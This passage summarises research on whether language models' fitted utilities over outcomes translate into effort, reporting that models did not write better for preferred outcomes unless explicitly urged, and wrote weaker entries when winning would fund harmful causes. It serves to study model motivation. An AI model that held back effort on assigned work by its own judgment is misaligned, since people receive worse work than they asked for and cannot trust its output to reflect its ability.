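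Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This gives some support to the realist view of utility, but a formula can extract information that the model doesn't use when it acts.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted Thurstone utilities for seven models in four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

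The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking for half the entries and from the bottom third for the other half. Three other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

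The entries with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. In none of the 28 combinations of model and task did they win significantly more than half. Other changes to the prompt had clear effects:

| Change to the prompt | Win rate | Significant combinations, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 |
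| Explicit appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer, instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

So the models could write better, and the judges could tell when they did. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices between outcomes are no evidence that those outcomes motivate it.

Without the appeal for effort, the models did not do their best for an outcome that they presumably value. The appeal raised quality even though both versions promised the same prize, funding for treatment at a children's hospital. This counts against explaining the equal quality as expected utility maximisation. That explanation assumes that the models have no reason to hold back effort, in which case a maximiser should do its best for any outcome it prefers to nothing, however it ranks that outcome, and quality should be equal.

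A better defence is that the models didn't believe the promise. An agent that thinks no sponsor exists has no reason to write better for a preferred outcome, whatever its utilities are. One result suggests that models don't ignore the promised outcome entirely. When winning would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no stated outcome. But training had probably taught the models to avoid these causes, so the low win rate may reflect a trained reluctance to help with harmful projects rather than a calculation about consequences.

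Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predict the advice they give on donations and which requests they refuse, but have mixed or no effects on how well they perform tasks. Giving advice or refusing a request is a choice between options that the prompt describes, whereas the quality of an essay affects the promised outcome only through a chain of events that the model would have to consider while writing.
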